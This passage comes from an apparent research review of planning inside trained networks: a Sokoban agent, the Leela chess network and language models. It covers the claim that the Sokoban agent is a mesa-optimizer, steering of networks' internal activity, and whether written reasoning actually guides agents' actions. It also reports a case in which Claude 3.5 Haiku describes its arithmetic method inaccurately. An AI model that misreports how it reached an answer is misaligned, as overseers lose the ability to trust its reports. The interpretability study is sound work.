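The network also learned to delay without being forced to, sometimes walking in a circle without touching a box, even though every step lowered its score. Taufeeque and colleagues recorded 13,702 of these cycles on medium levels, mostly starting in the first five steps. At the start of a cycle, the decoded plan was worse than at comparable moments in other games (an F1 score of 51 per cent compared with 68 per cent), and it then improved faster than usual. Forcing the agent to wait for six steps removed about three-quarters of the early cycles. When the researchers retrained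 the network with an option to stand still for a smaller penalty, standing still replaced much of the circling.

They call this pacing purposeful. The results do suggest that training favoured it because it gives the network extra computing time, but the network may not keep track of whether it is pacing. A probe for whether it was pacing scored only 31 per cent, compared with 12.8 per cent for always answering "yes". Pacing could be a habit that an unfinished plan triggers.

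### Changing the plan to change the route

The third step is intervention. Bush and colleagues designed levels with a short route and a long route, along which the agent had to either walk to the boxes or push a box to a target. Without intervention, the agent took the short route.

To redirect the agent, the researchers used the patterns their probes had learned. They added the pattern for "never" to the network's memory of squares on the short route, and the pattern for the appropriate direction to its memory of a square at the start of the long route. They counted an attempt as successful only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they also tried adding random patterns of similar strength. They used 200 levels of each kind, made by rotating and reflecting 25 originals.

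| Layer altered | Agent's route: plan pattern | Agent's route: random pattern | Box's route: plan pattern | Box's route: random pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Second | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Third | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random patterns redirected the agent in about three levels out of ten on average, though success varied widely between patterns. Disturbing the short route is therefore sometimes enough to send the agent the other way in these simple levels. The plan patterns still succeeded much more often, especially in the third layer. The decoded routes also changed to match the new behaviour, as they should if the intervention works by changing the plan.

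The effect was weaker in ordinary play. Taufeeque and colleagues made single changes to the plan at about 24,000 moments in hard levels. Changing a box's planned direction had the intended effect in 49.3 per cent of cases. When they tried all three alternative directions, at least one worked in 82.5 per cent of cases. For the agent's own steps, the figures were 7.1 and 20.7 per cent.

The researchers suggest that changing one square leaves the old plan in place on all the others, so the network's memory contradicts itself. The network also tended to avoid pushes that would obviously trap a box, and it usually went back to a better plan once the researchers stopped interfering. A network that only replayed a stored route would be unlikely to recover like this.

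### Does the network evaluate its plans?

The probes and the growing routes are good evidence that the network forms plans, and the interventions are good evidence that it acts on them. Bush and colleagues' definition of planning also requires the network to evaluate its plans, but the original evidence for that is weaker because it consists of examples.

In one example, the decoded plan at first has a box going by the shortest route, down a passage into a corridor. This can't work because the box would block the corridor, so the agent couldn't get to the far side to push it along or reach another box beyond it. Over the next few passes, a longer route that works replaces this one. In other examples, the network switches which box goes to which target, or finds a new route after the researchers add a wall mid-game.

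The network seems to evaluate its plans in these examples, but the levels were built to make such revisions visible, and Bush and colleagues didn't measure how often the network drops bad plans rather than good ones. A plan could also change without any evaluation if the network first produced a default route and then, a few passes later, applied a stored correction for that arrangement of walls.

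In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues looked for stronger evidence of search and didn't find it. They define search as generating several partial or complete plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and choosing the one with the highest value. They found no sign of separate values for competing plans. They could read the network's estimate of its total future reward almost perfectly from its average activity, but they suspect this only reflects how many squares the agent is going to step on. The amount of waiting a level required also didn't match how much work it took A*, a standard search program. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network doesn't search in this sense.

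### The circuit that builds the plan

Later work by some of the same researchers strengthens the case for evaluation. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) traced how the network's weights build the plan. Each of the three layers has 32 numbers per square, and they treated each number as a channel, a map of values across the whole board, giving 96 channels in total. In 59 of these, which they call path channels, high or low values mark squares that a box or the agent will later leave in particular directions.

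The current contents of a square explained these channels poorly, with correlations below 0.2. Adding the agent's and boxes' future moves to the explanation raised the average correlation to 0.66 for the channels that track boxes. Erasing what the path channels had stored from earlier steps cut the success rate by 57.6 per cent, compared with 10.5 per cent for the other 37 channels.

The network builds a route in four stages, which overlap in time:

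1. Boxes and targets produce high values on the squares next to them, which start short pieces of a route.
2. Certain weights copy a high value to the next square in the same direction, so routes grow forward from boxes and backward from targets. Weaker weights allow turns, so a route tends to go straight until something stops it.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values. These spread back along a route that has run into an obstacle and erase it, which lets another route grow.
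4. Where two routes leave the same square in different directions, each suppresses the other, and the stronger one survives.

In the last stage, plans compete in a way that the 2024 study had not found. In one level with two equally good routes, the network normally settled on one within a couple of steps. When the researchers removed the weights through which the routes suppress each other, both routes stayed active.

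They also tested the third stage. In one large level, they changed the negative values at a wall to positive ones, and the network then tried to plan a route through the wall. Across 512 levels, they selected moments when part of a plan faded sharply after a neighbouring square had turned negative. Reversing the sign of that square prevented the fading in 85.1 per cent of cases in channels that hold plans for the distant future, and in 48.9 per cent in channels for the next ten steps or so. They attribute the lower figure to the short-term channels also using negative values for other purposes, such as the competition between routes.

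This is causal evidence that the network rejects routes because of where they lead. The weights that extend a route contain part of a world model, since they represent where a push will move a box and that walls block it. (Theorists have tried to prove that any agent able to reach deep enough goals must have such a model.) By Bush and colleagues' definition, dropping a route because it would hit a wall counts as evaluating a plan by its predicted consequences. The network therefore meets all three requirements, although the evidence shows only a narrow kind of evaluation.

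The network doesn't seem to compare how much reward different routes would bring. It loses points for each step, so a shorter route is better, but the values in the path channels don't reflect a route's length. The network usually picks the shorter route, but only because that route connects a box to a target first. Taufeeque and colleagues showed this by starting the network with two nearly complete routes in its memory, one 13 squares long and the other 7. The network chose the longer route when both had two squares left to fill in, but the shorter route when the longer one had three left instead.

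They argue that the network is nevertheless a mesa-optimizer, a trained system that pursues a goal through its own internal reasoning, and that this settles whether such agents exist. That depends on how much evaluation a system must do to count as a mesa-optimizer. Instead of comparing rewards, the network runs a race between routes. This takes less computation and usually finds a short route that works, but it fails when one route gets a head start.

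The account of the circuit is also incomplete, because the researchers can't explain when the network switches from one box to another. Moving the agent by one square, or slightly changing the shape of an obstacle, can change the chosen plan for no apparent reason. The circuit explains the route of a single box much better than conflicts between boxes, so the blocked corridor is still mainly an example.

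### Larger boards and longer routes

The network was built for boards of 10 by 10 squares, including the outer walls. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues replaced its final part with a simple readout so that they could test it on other sizes. The readout chose the same move as the original only 77.9 per cent of the time on medium levels, so the results may understate what the core of the network can do. With this readout, the network solved 221 of 486 published puzzles that fitted within the original size, and 64 of 484 that were more than ten squares in both directions. Many of these puzzles are hard for people too.

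The researchers also built simpler levels, in which a box has to follow a long zigzag path with no difficult choices. The network solved these levels up to 15 by 15 squares but failed at 16 by 16, however long it waited.

As a route gets longer, the values that represent it in the network fade, and on a very large board they die out after 10 to 15 squares. When Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the weights that maintain and extend routes by 1.2, without further training, the network solved zigzag levels up to 25 by 25. Larger increases could make the activity chaotic or leave the plan stuck in a loop. So the network's method of extending routes works on boards larger than those in training, but the original weights are only strong enough for the distances in its training levels.

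Even so, the network looks much further ahead than the simulated hunters' task required. The 2024 study used a discount factor of 0.97, so the 10 points for finishing a level still count for about 2.2 when the finish is 50 steps away. With the hunters' factor of 0.9, they would count for 0.05.

It is less clear how far the result extends to other networks. The 2025 study found similar circuits in four more networks of the same design. In the 2024 study, researchers also trained a network without memory, which can't benefit from waiting because it starts afresh at every move. A probe could still read future box pushes from it, with an F1 score of 84.5 per cent. A network can therefore represent future moves without passing the waiting test, although the researchers did not find the other signs of planning in this network.

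The design with a separate memory for each square also suits Sokoban unusually well. The network can store a route across the board as a route across its memory, and the same local weights can extend it anywhere. This makes this kind of planner easy to learn, although nobody built one in. Bush and colleagues report evidence of planning in a different type of network and preliminary evidence from a version of Pac-Man, and other researchers have found look-ahead in a chess network. But Bush and colleagues say it is still unknown whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

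### Future positions in a foraging agent

*Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (2025) moves closer to such an environment with ForageWorld, where model-free agents with recurrent memory look for patches of food and face predators. The agents' choice of which patches to revisit depended partly on the patches' distance and on past encounters with predators. Linear decoders could read an agent's position relative to its starting point from its internal state better than chance, up to 50 to 100 steps into the past and the future. The paper presents this as evidence that the agents can remember and plan over long horizons.

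This isn't causal evidence, and a decoder can easily beat chance if a forager stays in one area for a while or makes regular rounds. The result would suggest a plan only if a decoder that reads the internal state did better than one given only the agent's current position, its past positions and the food's location. The result resembles the first step of Bush and colleagues' procedure, but lacks the growing routes and changed behaviour that made the Sokoban case convincing.

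An experimenter could go further by finding two moments when agents stand in the same place but later head for different patches. If the part of the internal state that predicts the destination also determines it, copying that part from the first agent to the second should send the second agent to the first one's patch.

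## A chess network that looks ahead without search

Unlike Sokoban, chess has an opponent who answers every move. Strong chess programs usually handle this with an explicit planner. Leela Chess Zero, an openly available engine, combines a neural network with a tree search, which plays out many possible sequences of moves and replies. The network guides the search towards promising moves and estimates who is winning in the positions the search reaches. The engine then plays the move the search visited most often.

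Several researchers have studied the network with the search removed. It receives a position, passes it once through 15 layers and gives each legal move a probability. A bot that uses a similar network without search has reached ratings above 2,600 on the chess site Lichess, far better than most amateurs but below the best human players.

Such strength doesn't show that the network looks ahead. Its designers trained it to match the results of searches by an earlier version of Leela, so its training examples came from an explicit planner. The network may have stored those results as judgements about kinds of position, much as the guard robot stored the results of its overnight training, or it may have learned to work out some future moves itself.

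### Puzzles that a weaker network fails

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) tested for learned look-ahead in positions where simple judgements tend to fail. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning move and a record of the best play that follows it. They kept a puzzle only if Leela's network gave each of the player's correct moves a probability of at least 50 per cent and a much smaller network gave none of them more than 10 per cent. The smaller network also had to give the opponent's reply a fairly high probability, so that each puzzle had one clear line of play. This left about 22,500 puzzles.

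In one of them, White wins by moving a knight to g6 (the letter names the column and the number the row). Black's only reply is to take the knight with a pawn, and White's rook then moves from d4 to h4 with checkmate. The researchers count each side's moves separately, so the rook's move is the third. Giving up the knight looks like a blunder unless the player foresees the rook's move.

This selection favours sacrifices. In 83 per cent of the remaining puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, compared with 47 per cent of the original puzzles. The results therefore don't show how often the network looks ahead in ordinary positions, and Jenner and colleagues don't claim it always does.

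### Swapping in activity from an altered position

The network keeps a separate list of 768 numbers for each of the 64 squares and updates it at every layer. A move's final score depends only on the lists for the square the piece leaves and the target square where it lands. Jenner and colleagues guessed that the network would also store information about future moves in the lists for the squares those moves involve.

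They tested this with an intervention called activation patching:

1. Make many small changes to the position, such as adding a pawn or moving a piece. Choose one that makes Leela's network reject the winning move but hardly affects the smaller network.
2. Run Leela's network on the altered position and record its activity.
3. Run it on the original position, but at one layer replace the numbers for one square with those from the altered position.
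4. Measure how far the probability of the winning move falls.

A large fall means the network was using information on that square that differs between the two positions. The choice of alteration matters because a simple rule could detect an obvious change, such as a new pawn attacking g6. A change that the smaller network misses is more likely to matter only to a player that looks ahead.

In the knight puzzle, the altered position differs from the original on h6, so replacing the numbers for that square had the largest effect in the early layers. In the last layers, g6 mattered most, because the network computes the score of the knight's move from the numbers for that square. In the layers between, the most important square was h4, where the rook lands on the third move.

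The same pattern held on average across the puzzles. The researchers measured effects in log odds, the logarithm of the winning move's probability divided by the combined probability of all other moves. About two-thirds of the way through the network, replacing the numbers for the third move's target square lowered the log odds by 1.88, enough to reduce a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. Among squares that were neither altered nor the target of the first or third move, the largest effect in each puzzle averaged 0.55, enough to reduce 50 per cent to about 37 per cent.

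A stored pattern could explain part of this result. If the network had learned that a knight sacrifice on g6 works whenever a rook can reach h4, then h4 would affect its choice of move even if it never computed what the rook would do there.

### From the future move back to the present one

The network is a transformer, in which components called attention heads copy information between squares. Each head has 64 × 64 = 4,096 weights, one for each pair of squares, which set how much information passes from one to the other.

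One head late in the network stood out because it often had a large weight for passing information from the third move's target square to the first move's target square. Setting this weight to zero lowered the log odds of the winning move by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles, enough to reduce a probability of 50 per cent to 18 per cent. Removing the head's other 4,095 weights together had a much smaller effect. In the minority of puzzles where the opponent's reply landed on a different square from the first move, removing the other weights had the larger effect, so the head may do something else in those positions.

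Other heads connect squares that a particular type of piece could move between. The "rook heads", for example, could compute which squares a rook on h4 would attack. Jenner and colleagues blocked the information leaving the third move's target square through the heads for the piece that moves there. They kept the link to the square the piece comes from, so that the network could still represent the move itself. This lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60 per cent of the puzzles whose winning line continued beyond the third move. Blocking the heads for other pieces, or blocking a random square instead, had little effect.

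This is the study's best evidence that the network works out the consequences of a future move, because recalling a stored pattern would not obviously require information about the squares a rook could reach from h4. However, the heads probably also perform simpler functions, and the researchers don't know the exact procedure the network follows.

A probe trained on the network's activity, and given the target square of the first move, found the third move's target square in 92 per cent of puzzles. The same kind of probe on a network with random weights was right in 15 per cent. The 92 per cent figure is high partly because the study used only puzzles with one clear line that the network plays correctly.

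### The opponent's reply

Jenner and colleagues found no comparable effect for the target square of the second move, the opponent's reply, in puzzles where it differs from the first move's target square. In most of the puzzles the two squares are the same, so their effects can't be separated. If the network worked through the line one move at a time, the second move's square should matter as well.

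They are unsure why but suggest two possible reasons. The reply may be so obvious in these puzzles that the network needs little information about it, or losing that information may not make the first move look any worse. If the network no longer predicted that the pawn would take on g6, moving the knight there would seem safer, so the probability of that move should not fall.

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found that probes could read the opponent's replies from the same network with high accuracy, although patching again showed no strong direct effect. The opponent's second reply was harder to read than the player's move after it.

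The network therefore contains information about what the opponent will do, but these experiments don't show that this information affects its choice of move. Even if it did, a forced reply reveals little about an opponent. The network could represent "the pawn takes the knight" as a fact about the position, much as the Sokoban network represents a wall. The version tested in both studies receives only the current position as input, so it can't distinguish a careless opponent from a cautious one. And as in the simulated hunt, everything is in view, so there are no false beliefs to track.

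Patching might reveal more in positions where a tempting first move fails because of one strong reply. If the network relies on information about that reply, erasing the information should make the network switch to the tempting move.

### The fifth and seventh moves, and other lines

Cruz extended the tests to longer lines, including about 2,200 puzzles in which the best line has seven moves, four of them the player's. Patching the fifth move's target square affected the choice of first move in most groups of puzzles, but by very different amounts.

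The size of the effect depended on which moves shared a square. It was strongest when the opponent had just captured the piece that the player moved last, and weakest when the player's next move captured the piece that the opponent had just moved. This order held for the third and fifth moves, and less clearly for the seventh. The head that passes information back from the third move also passed it back from the fifth and, in a few groups, slightly from the seventh. Cruz concludes that the network uses similar mechanisms at different distances instead of a separate rule for each.

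The probe was less accurate for moves further ahead. For the seventh move, it did only slightly better than one trained on a network with random weights, and patching had a small effect. Cruz therefore places the seventh move near the limit of the network's look-ahead.

That limit applies to what these methods can detect on these puzzles. The network only has to choose the first move, which it may often be able to do without working out the whole line. It also has a fixed number of layers and, unlike the Sokoban network, can't delay a move to compute for longer.

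Planning can also involve more than one line. From about 4 million puzzles, Cruz selected 609 in which the network had no clear preference between two first moves, each with a clear continuation. Patching the third move's target square in one line often made the network more likely to choose the first move of the other line. This suggests that the network follows both lines and that each line supports its own first move.

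The result is weaker evidence that the network compares the two lines. The probabilities of all moves must add up to 100 per cent, so lowering the probability of one of two leading moves will usually raise that of the other. The main attention head also seemed to process the two lines independently. Each group in the test had only 36 to 111 puzzles. Cruz says the study can't settle whether the network truly plans or uses sophisticated pattern matching.

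### Solutions found and then overridden

Jenner and colleagues examined only puzzles that the network solved, so they couldn't see what happens when look-ahead favours one move and the network chooses another. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) studied such failures in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* by switching off the contributions of later layers to see which move the network would choose if it stopped at each layer. Using similar selection rules, they collected 8,648 "forgotten" puzzles, in which an intermediate layer found the solution but the final output was a different move.

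In one of these puzzles, the player can force checkmate in two moves by capturing on f1 with the queen. The network instead prefers to move the queen to c8, which loses:

| Where the network stops | Queen takes on f1 | Queen to c8 |
|---|---|---|
| After the first layer | 45.7% | 0.02% |
| Three layers before the end | 60.3% | 0.06% |
| Two layers before the end | 88.3% | 0.07% |
| One layer before the end | 30.6% | 2.4% |
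| Final output | 5.8% | 37.0% |

The winning capture already ranked first after the first layer, far too early for look-ahead to explain it. Early layers tend to rank captures of any kind highly, so an intermediate layer can put the right move first just because it is a capture.

Sandmann and colleagues therefore repeated the earlier tests on the forgotten puzzles. The third move's target square again had an unusually large effect. Probes identified that square in up to 79 per cent of cases, compared with 90 per cent for solved puzzles.

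They also removed the single weight that carries information back from the third move, testing this on 2,068 puzzles in which patching had detected look-ahead and the winning move was still in the lead one layer before the end. The winning move lost its lead in 29.9 per cent of these puzzles, compared with 9.8 per cent when they removed all the head's other weights instead. When they removed both this weight and the corresponding weight in a second head, the winning move lost its lead in 44.4 per cent.

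These figures are minimum estimates of how often the intermediate solution depends on look-ahead, because the information can also take other paths through the network. In the remaining puzzles, a general bias toward checks and captures may have been enough to rank the right move first.

The network's final choices were mostly more cautious than the solutions they replaced. About 87 per cent of the solutions involved a sacrifice, and in 68 per cent of the puzzles the network switched to a quiet move. To measure this caution, the researchers calculated how the moves each layer favoured would change the hand-written scores that Stockfish 8, an older chess engine, gives to features such as king safety and threats. Early and middle layers tended to favour attacking the opponent's king and making threats, while late layers gave more weight to protecting the network's own king and reducing the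 opponent's threats.

To test whether this preference caused the failures, the researchers added a fixed pattern to the network's activity one layer before the end. The pattern, which they derived from ordinary games instead of puzzles, reduced the weight on countering the opponent's threats. With the pattern added, the network solved 71.7 per cent of the forgotten puzzles.

This is good evidence that a learned preference for safe play contributes to the failures, but the percentage probably overstates how many it explains. Chess puzzles often have aggressive solutions, so steering the network towards aggressive moves should help even when it had not found a solution in an earlier layer. In a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same steering led the network to solve 34.4 per cent of those that no layer had solved without it. The network newly solved 519 puzzles and failed 129 that it had previously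 solved. Steering in random directions helped much less, so the improvement doesn't come just from disturbing the network.

The final layers usually improve play. In a tournament between versions that stopped at different layers, the complete network was rated 2,268, compared with 1,670 for the version that stopped one layer earlier. Caution learned from ordinary games may carry over to rare positions where it is wrong.

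Sandmann and colleagues ran the search used in training on the forgotten puzzles to test whether the network had learned the safe move by copying a search that preferred it. On average, 93.1 per cent of the search's visits went to the winning move, so the training target would have favoured the solution. With enough search, the complete engine also finds the solutions that its network drops.

### When look-ahead decides the move

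In the queen puzzle, removing the weight that carries information back from the third move lowered the winning capture's probability from 5.8 to 1.0 per cent, a fall of 1.79 in log odds. That is nearly as large as the average effect Jenner and colleagues found when they patched the third move's target square. However, the network didn't choose the capture either before or after the change.

A mechanism can therefore predict future moves, and affect the probabilities of the moves available now, without deciding which one the network plays. Log odds measure how strongly the mechanism favours a move, but the choice also depends on how strongly the rest of the network favours the alternatives. A better test of whether look-ahead decided a move is to remove it and check that the network's choice changes, then check that similar disturbances elsewhere leave the choice unchanged. In the puzzles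 that Jenner and colleagues' network solved, a fall in the move's probability from 50 to 13 per cent would probably often change the choice, but they report effects as changes in log odds and don't count how often the move changed.

A wrong move is equally poor evidence that look-ahead is missing, because the network can miss a checkmate in two moves even when its internal activity contains information about the mating line. This information doesn't mean that the whole network had recognised the win. The network also estimates the chances of winning, and in the queen puzzle that estimate was 1.4 per cent before the capture and 99.8 per cent when the researchers showed it the position after the capture. Sandmann and colleagues explain that the estimate reflects the moves the network is likely to play, so it stays low when the network is unlikely to play the winning one.

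## How far ahead language models plan, silently and in writing

The chess network chooses a move in one pass through its layers, and its look-ahead fades at about the seventh move. A language model also makes one pass for each token (a word or part of a word), but each pass takes in the text written so far. The model can therefore plan both within a pass and in the text it writes.

**Silent planning** happens in the network's internal activity, before the planned words appear. **Written planning** is part of the text, so it is input to every later pass through the network. Many recent models write a chain of thought, which is reasoning that comes before an answer or an action.

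### A rhyme chosen before the line

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, finishes a rhyming couplet. In the first line, a man sees a carrot and has to grab it. Haiku's second line was "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers expected Haiku to improvise, writing six sensible words and only then looking for a rhyme.

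To look inside the model, they built an approximate copy of it from 30 million features, patterns of activity that often correspond to a recognisable concept such as a particular word. At the line break, before the second line began, features for the sound of "grab it" had activated features for "rabbit" and "habit". The researchers then changed these features in Haiku itself:

- When they suppressed "rabbit", the line tended to end in "habit", and the words leading up to the ending changed to suit it.
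- When they suppressed both words and added a feature for "green", Haiku wrote a different line that ended in "green".
- The same change had no effect at any position other than the line break.

In 25 randomly chosen poems, adding "rabbit" or "green" made the line end with the added word in 70 per cent of cases.

Haiku therefore represents a future word and writes towards it. There is less evidence that it evaluates its plans, as Bush and colleagues' definition requires. In one of the 25 poems, the first line ended in "light", but Haiku still wrote towards "green", which doesn't rhyme. Its sound features may help to select candidate words, but in that example nothing rejected a bad one.

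Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Claude 3.5 Haiku may not always plan, or the method may miss some plans. They also say that their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that the examples they published are cases where it worked.

### Thirteen planned programs out of sixty

Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, turned the rhyme experiment into a general test with two criteria:

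1. A feature that is active early on promotes a word that the model will write later.
2. Suppressing that feature changes the next token and at least one of the tokens in between, and the later word no longer appears.

If a feature meets only the first criterion and affects the output only just before the word appears, the researchers call it improvisation.

Given the carrot couplet, Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, ended its line with "habit". No feature met both criteria. Features for the word's sound and for the idea of compulsion ("had to grab") combined only at the last word. Both models produced a valid rhyme, so you can't tell from the poems alone which one planned.

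The researchers also tested Gemma on 60 short programming tasks that it could solve. It planned in 13 tasks and improvised in 11. In those 11, a feature for a later word was already active, so a test that only checked for such features would have counted them as planned. The other 36 tasks received neither label. The researchers set a case aside if the later word already appears in the prompt, because the model may only be attending to it, or if suppressing the feature turns the output into nonsense.

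In one planned task, Gemma had to sort a list of pairs by their second element. Programmers count from zero, so the finished line of code contains a "1" to pick out that element. A feature for "1" was already active eight tokens earlier, when Gemma was about to write a comma. Suppressing the feature made Gemma close the bracket instead of writing the comma, and the program failed its test. However, the feature might also represent the instruction to sort by the second element, in which case suppressing it would remove part of the task as well as the plan.

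Plans can also lead to the wrong answer. An earlier version of Gemma that was not trained to follow instructions solved all 11 improvised tasks but only 7 of the 13 planned ones. In one task it was writing towards two different formulas, and suppressing the feature for a misplaced minus sign made it write the correct one. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports planning circuits in other language models that resemble those in Haiku.

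### How many steps fit into one pass

Choosing a rhyme in advance gives the model a word to aim for but doesn't require it to work through a chain of steps. *The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) measured how long a chain of steps models can work through silently.

The task is to find the path from a starting point to a target in a star-shaped network. Suppose the starting point connects to A, B and C. A leads to D and then G, B leads to E and then H, and C leads to F and then I. The model receives a list of these connections, along with the start and the target. If the target is H, the model has to name B, the first point after the start. It can find B by tracing the path back from H to E and from E to B. The depth is the number of points on each branch, which is three here.

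Shortcuts fail because all the branches have the same length and shape, so a model can't tell from A, B or C alone which one leads to H. With three branches, a model that just names a neighbour of the start is right a third of the time. The researchers left out depth two, where the answer is always the point next to the target. They also asked only for the first point, because the rest of the path is easy to follow once the model is on the right branch.

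They trained each model on a single depth and gave feedback only on the final answer. A model passed a depth if it scored detectably above guessing with at least one number of branches:

| Model and training | Greatest depth |
|---|---|
| Small network trained from scratch | 3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B with extra training | 3 |
| Qwen3-32B and GPT-4o with extra training | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 with examples in the prompt and written reasoning switched off | 7 |
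| Best result at depths greater than those in training | 8 |
| Small network trained on a mixture of shallow and deep problems | At least 15 |
| Models trained to write out each step | 20, the deepest tested |

The result for mixed training comes from earlier work by Saparov and colleagues, whose small networks were nearly perfect at 15 steps. The limit of three to five steps therefore reflects what models discover during training rather than what they can compute in one pass. A deeper problem only requires repeating the same step more times, but a model gets no credit for a procedure that stops one step short. Models trained on problems of six, seven or eight steps never did better than guessing, yet models that had learned to solve five-step problems could solve some of these.

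The errors suggest that the models do work backwards. In 95 per cent of its errors, Qwen2.5-7B chose the right branch but named a point further along it, as if it had stopped tracing too early.

Tracing back from the target involves no choices, because only one connection leads back from each point. The task therefore measures how many steps a model can chain together, and a model could do well without comparing alternative plans. But the task is unusually hard in another way, because real problems often contain clues that let a model skip steps. Seven is only a lower bound for GPT-5.4, which the researchers couldn't train further, and they didn't test any newer models.

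### What a model foresees while it is reasoning

A model that writes out its reasoning might silently work out later steps before writing them. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, trained probes to predict what would follow, based on a model's internal activity at each token. They used 12 kinds of task and two models, Qwen3-32B and a smaller one they had trained on these tasks to reason briefly and decisively.

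For the smaller model, the probe's five best guesses included the correct token more than half the time for each of the next two tokens. Accuracy then generally fell up to the eighth token, the furthest tested. The probe predicted later tokens well only in tasks where the written reasoning follows a regular pattern. Predictions of how long the reasoning would be were also mostly poor, but they were good in two tasks where that length simply follows the length of the input.

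In the Parity task, the model has to say whether a digit occurs an even or odd number of times in a sequence, and it works through the digits one by one in writing. Until the model had processed the last digit, the probe gave the correct answer a probability of about 50 per cent, no better than guessing. Afterwards, the probability rose to 97 per cent for the smaller model and 94 per cent for Qwen3-32B.

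This is good evidence that the models don't work out the answer silently in advance. It is weaker evidence that they have no plan, because someone who plans to count a jar of coins doesn't know the total beforehand either. The plan could be the counting procedure, which a probe for the answer would miss.

In questions about common knowledge, the probe could often decode an answer from the first few tokens. These early answers were less accurate than those the model gave when made to answer without reasoning, so Xu, Yu and colleagues interpret them as a rough impression rather than the result of a plan. They can still be used to skip the written reasoning when the probe's confidence is high. Qwen3-32B skipped it this way for 16.2 per cent of the questions in one common-sense test, and its average accuracy over all the tasks hardly changed.

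The short horizon for individual tokens is compatible with the rhyme experiment. Haiku had chosen the last word of its line while most of the words before it could still vary, and averaging a probe's results over all tokens can easily hide a plan for one of them.

### Does the written reasoning guide the action?

In the path-finding task, writing out the steps extends the planning horizon from fewer than ten steps to at least twenty. But a model could also choose an action silently and then write a justification for it. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. Its internal features showed a different method, in which one pathway estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out the last digit.

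Researchers can test whether the text matters by removing or changing it and seeing what the model does. Mouseli and Moayedi (2026), in *Computation, Not Memory*, did this with agents that had to archive files without touching any that were locked. The agents occasionally got a message that a file's lock had been switched, but not whether the file was now locked. A file that started unlocked was unlocked again after two switches. This makes the task similar to Parity, which models mostly fail without written steps.

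The prompt always included the list of past events and commands, so agents had the same information with or without written reasoning. Mouseli and Moayedi measured the share of attempts to move or delete a file that targeted a locked one. With written reasoning, this share fell from 22.8 per cent to between 1.4 and 2.3 per cent for Qwen3-8B, and from 15.2 per cent to between 3.4 and 4.8 per cent for Qwen3.5-9B.

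The content of the reasoning mattered too. Replacing it with a row of dots of the same length, reasoning from a different episode, or even an accurate table of which files were locked didn't produce the same benefit. Since the table wasn't enough, the agents apparently also needed the text to connect the state of the locks with the choice of command. When the researchers inserted reasoning written for a history in which one lock had a different state, the agents followed that reasoning even though it contradicted their own history.

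This is strong evidence that written reasoning guides these agents' actions. But the agents mainly use the text to work out the current state of the locks. This is closer to bookkeeping than to planning, because the task doesn't require them to compare future courses of action.

*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) describes a similar transplant in a larger set of decisions. The researchers combined the prompt for one decision with the first part of the reasoning for another, choosing pairs in which the agent had acted differently. When they inserted the first 90 per cent of the reasoning, the agent's preferred action matched the transplanted text in 68.9 per cent of 396 pairs. Even the first tenth influenced the agent's choice considerably. The opening may have described the other situation. If so, the transplant would have misinformed the agent about its situation as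 well as changing its plan.

Deleting the reasoning is a less reliable test. *Why2Speak* (2026) examines models that have to decide whether to intervene or stay silent. Cutting their reasoning short changed many decisions, but replacing the missing part with neutral filler of the same length changed even more of them, so some of the effect came from disrupting the usual format. Keeping the first half of the real reasoning brought decisions closer to the original ones, so the content also had some influence.

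Written reasoning influences actions more in some robot-control models than in others. *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (2026) gave a model a wrong instruction but replaced its reasoning with a correct version. This recovered 47.8 percentage points of the success rate lost to the wrong instruction. *When Reasoning Helps Action* (2026) found that corrected reasoning didn't detectably improve the success rate of a different model, DeepThinkVLA. Gibberish reasoning changed 22.2 per cent of DeepThinkVLA's short action sequences, while reversing the stated choice of action changed only 18.8 per cent. Its actions thus depend on the presence of some normal text, but don't reliably follow the content.

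### Notes that go out of date

Text can also carry a conclusion from one step of a long task to the next. Mouseli and Moayedi separated this use from the benefit of reasoning at the moment of action by deleting the earlier reasoning in some episodes. The table shows how often Qwen3-8B's attempts were aimed at locked files:

| Written reasoning | 8 turns | 16 turns |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.8% | 28.5% |
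| Before every action, deleted afterwards | 1.9% | 4.6% |
| Before every action, all kept | 1.4% | 1.7% |

In short episodes, nearly all the benefit came from reasoning afresh before each action. In longer ones, the agent made more errors when it couldn't see its earlier reasoning. The longer episodes were still short, at sixteen turns, and were run only with Qwen3-8B.

Stored notes also caused errors. Mouseli and Moayedi looked for cases where an agent had correctly noted that a file was unlocked, then told the agent that the file's lock had been switched. Without fresh reasoning, Qwen3-8B moved the newly locked file in 31 of 75 cases with its notes and in only 10 without them. Although the announcement was in its context, the model mostly acted on the old note, much as an agent with a cached policy keeps following it after the situation has changed.

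Fresh reasoning made the agent respond more to the announcements, but it still moved the locked file in 21 of the 75 cases. In all 21, the same file's lock had been switched earlier, and the agent's reasoning wrongly concluded that the file was unlocked. The researchers suspected that the agent was confusing the new event with the earlier one. In a repeat of the test, labelling each announcement with its place in the sequence reduced these errors from 26 to 13.

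### Agents that left each other messages

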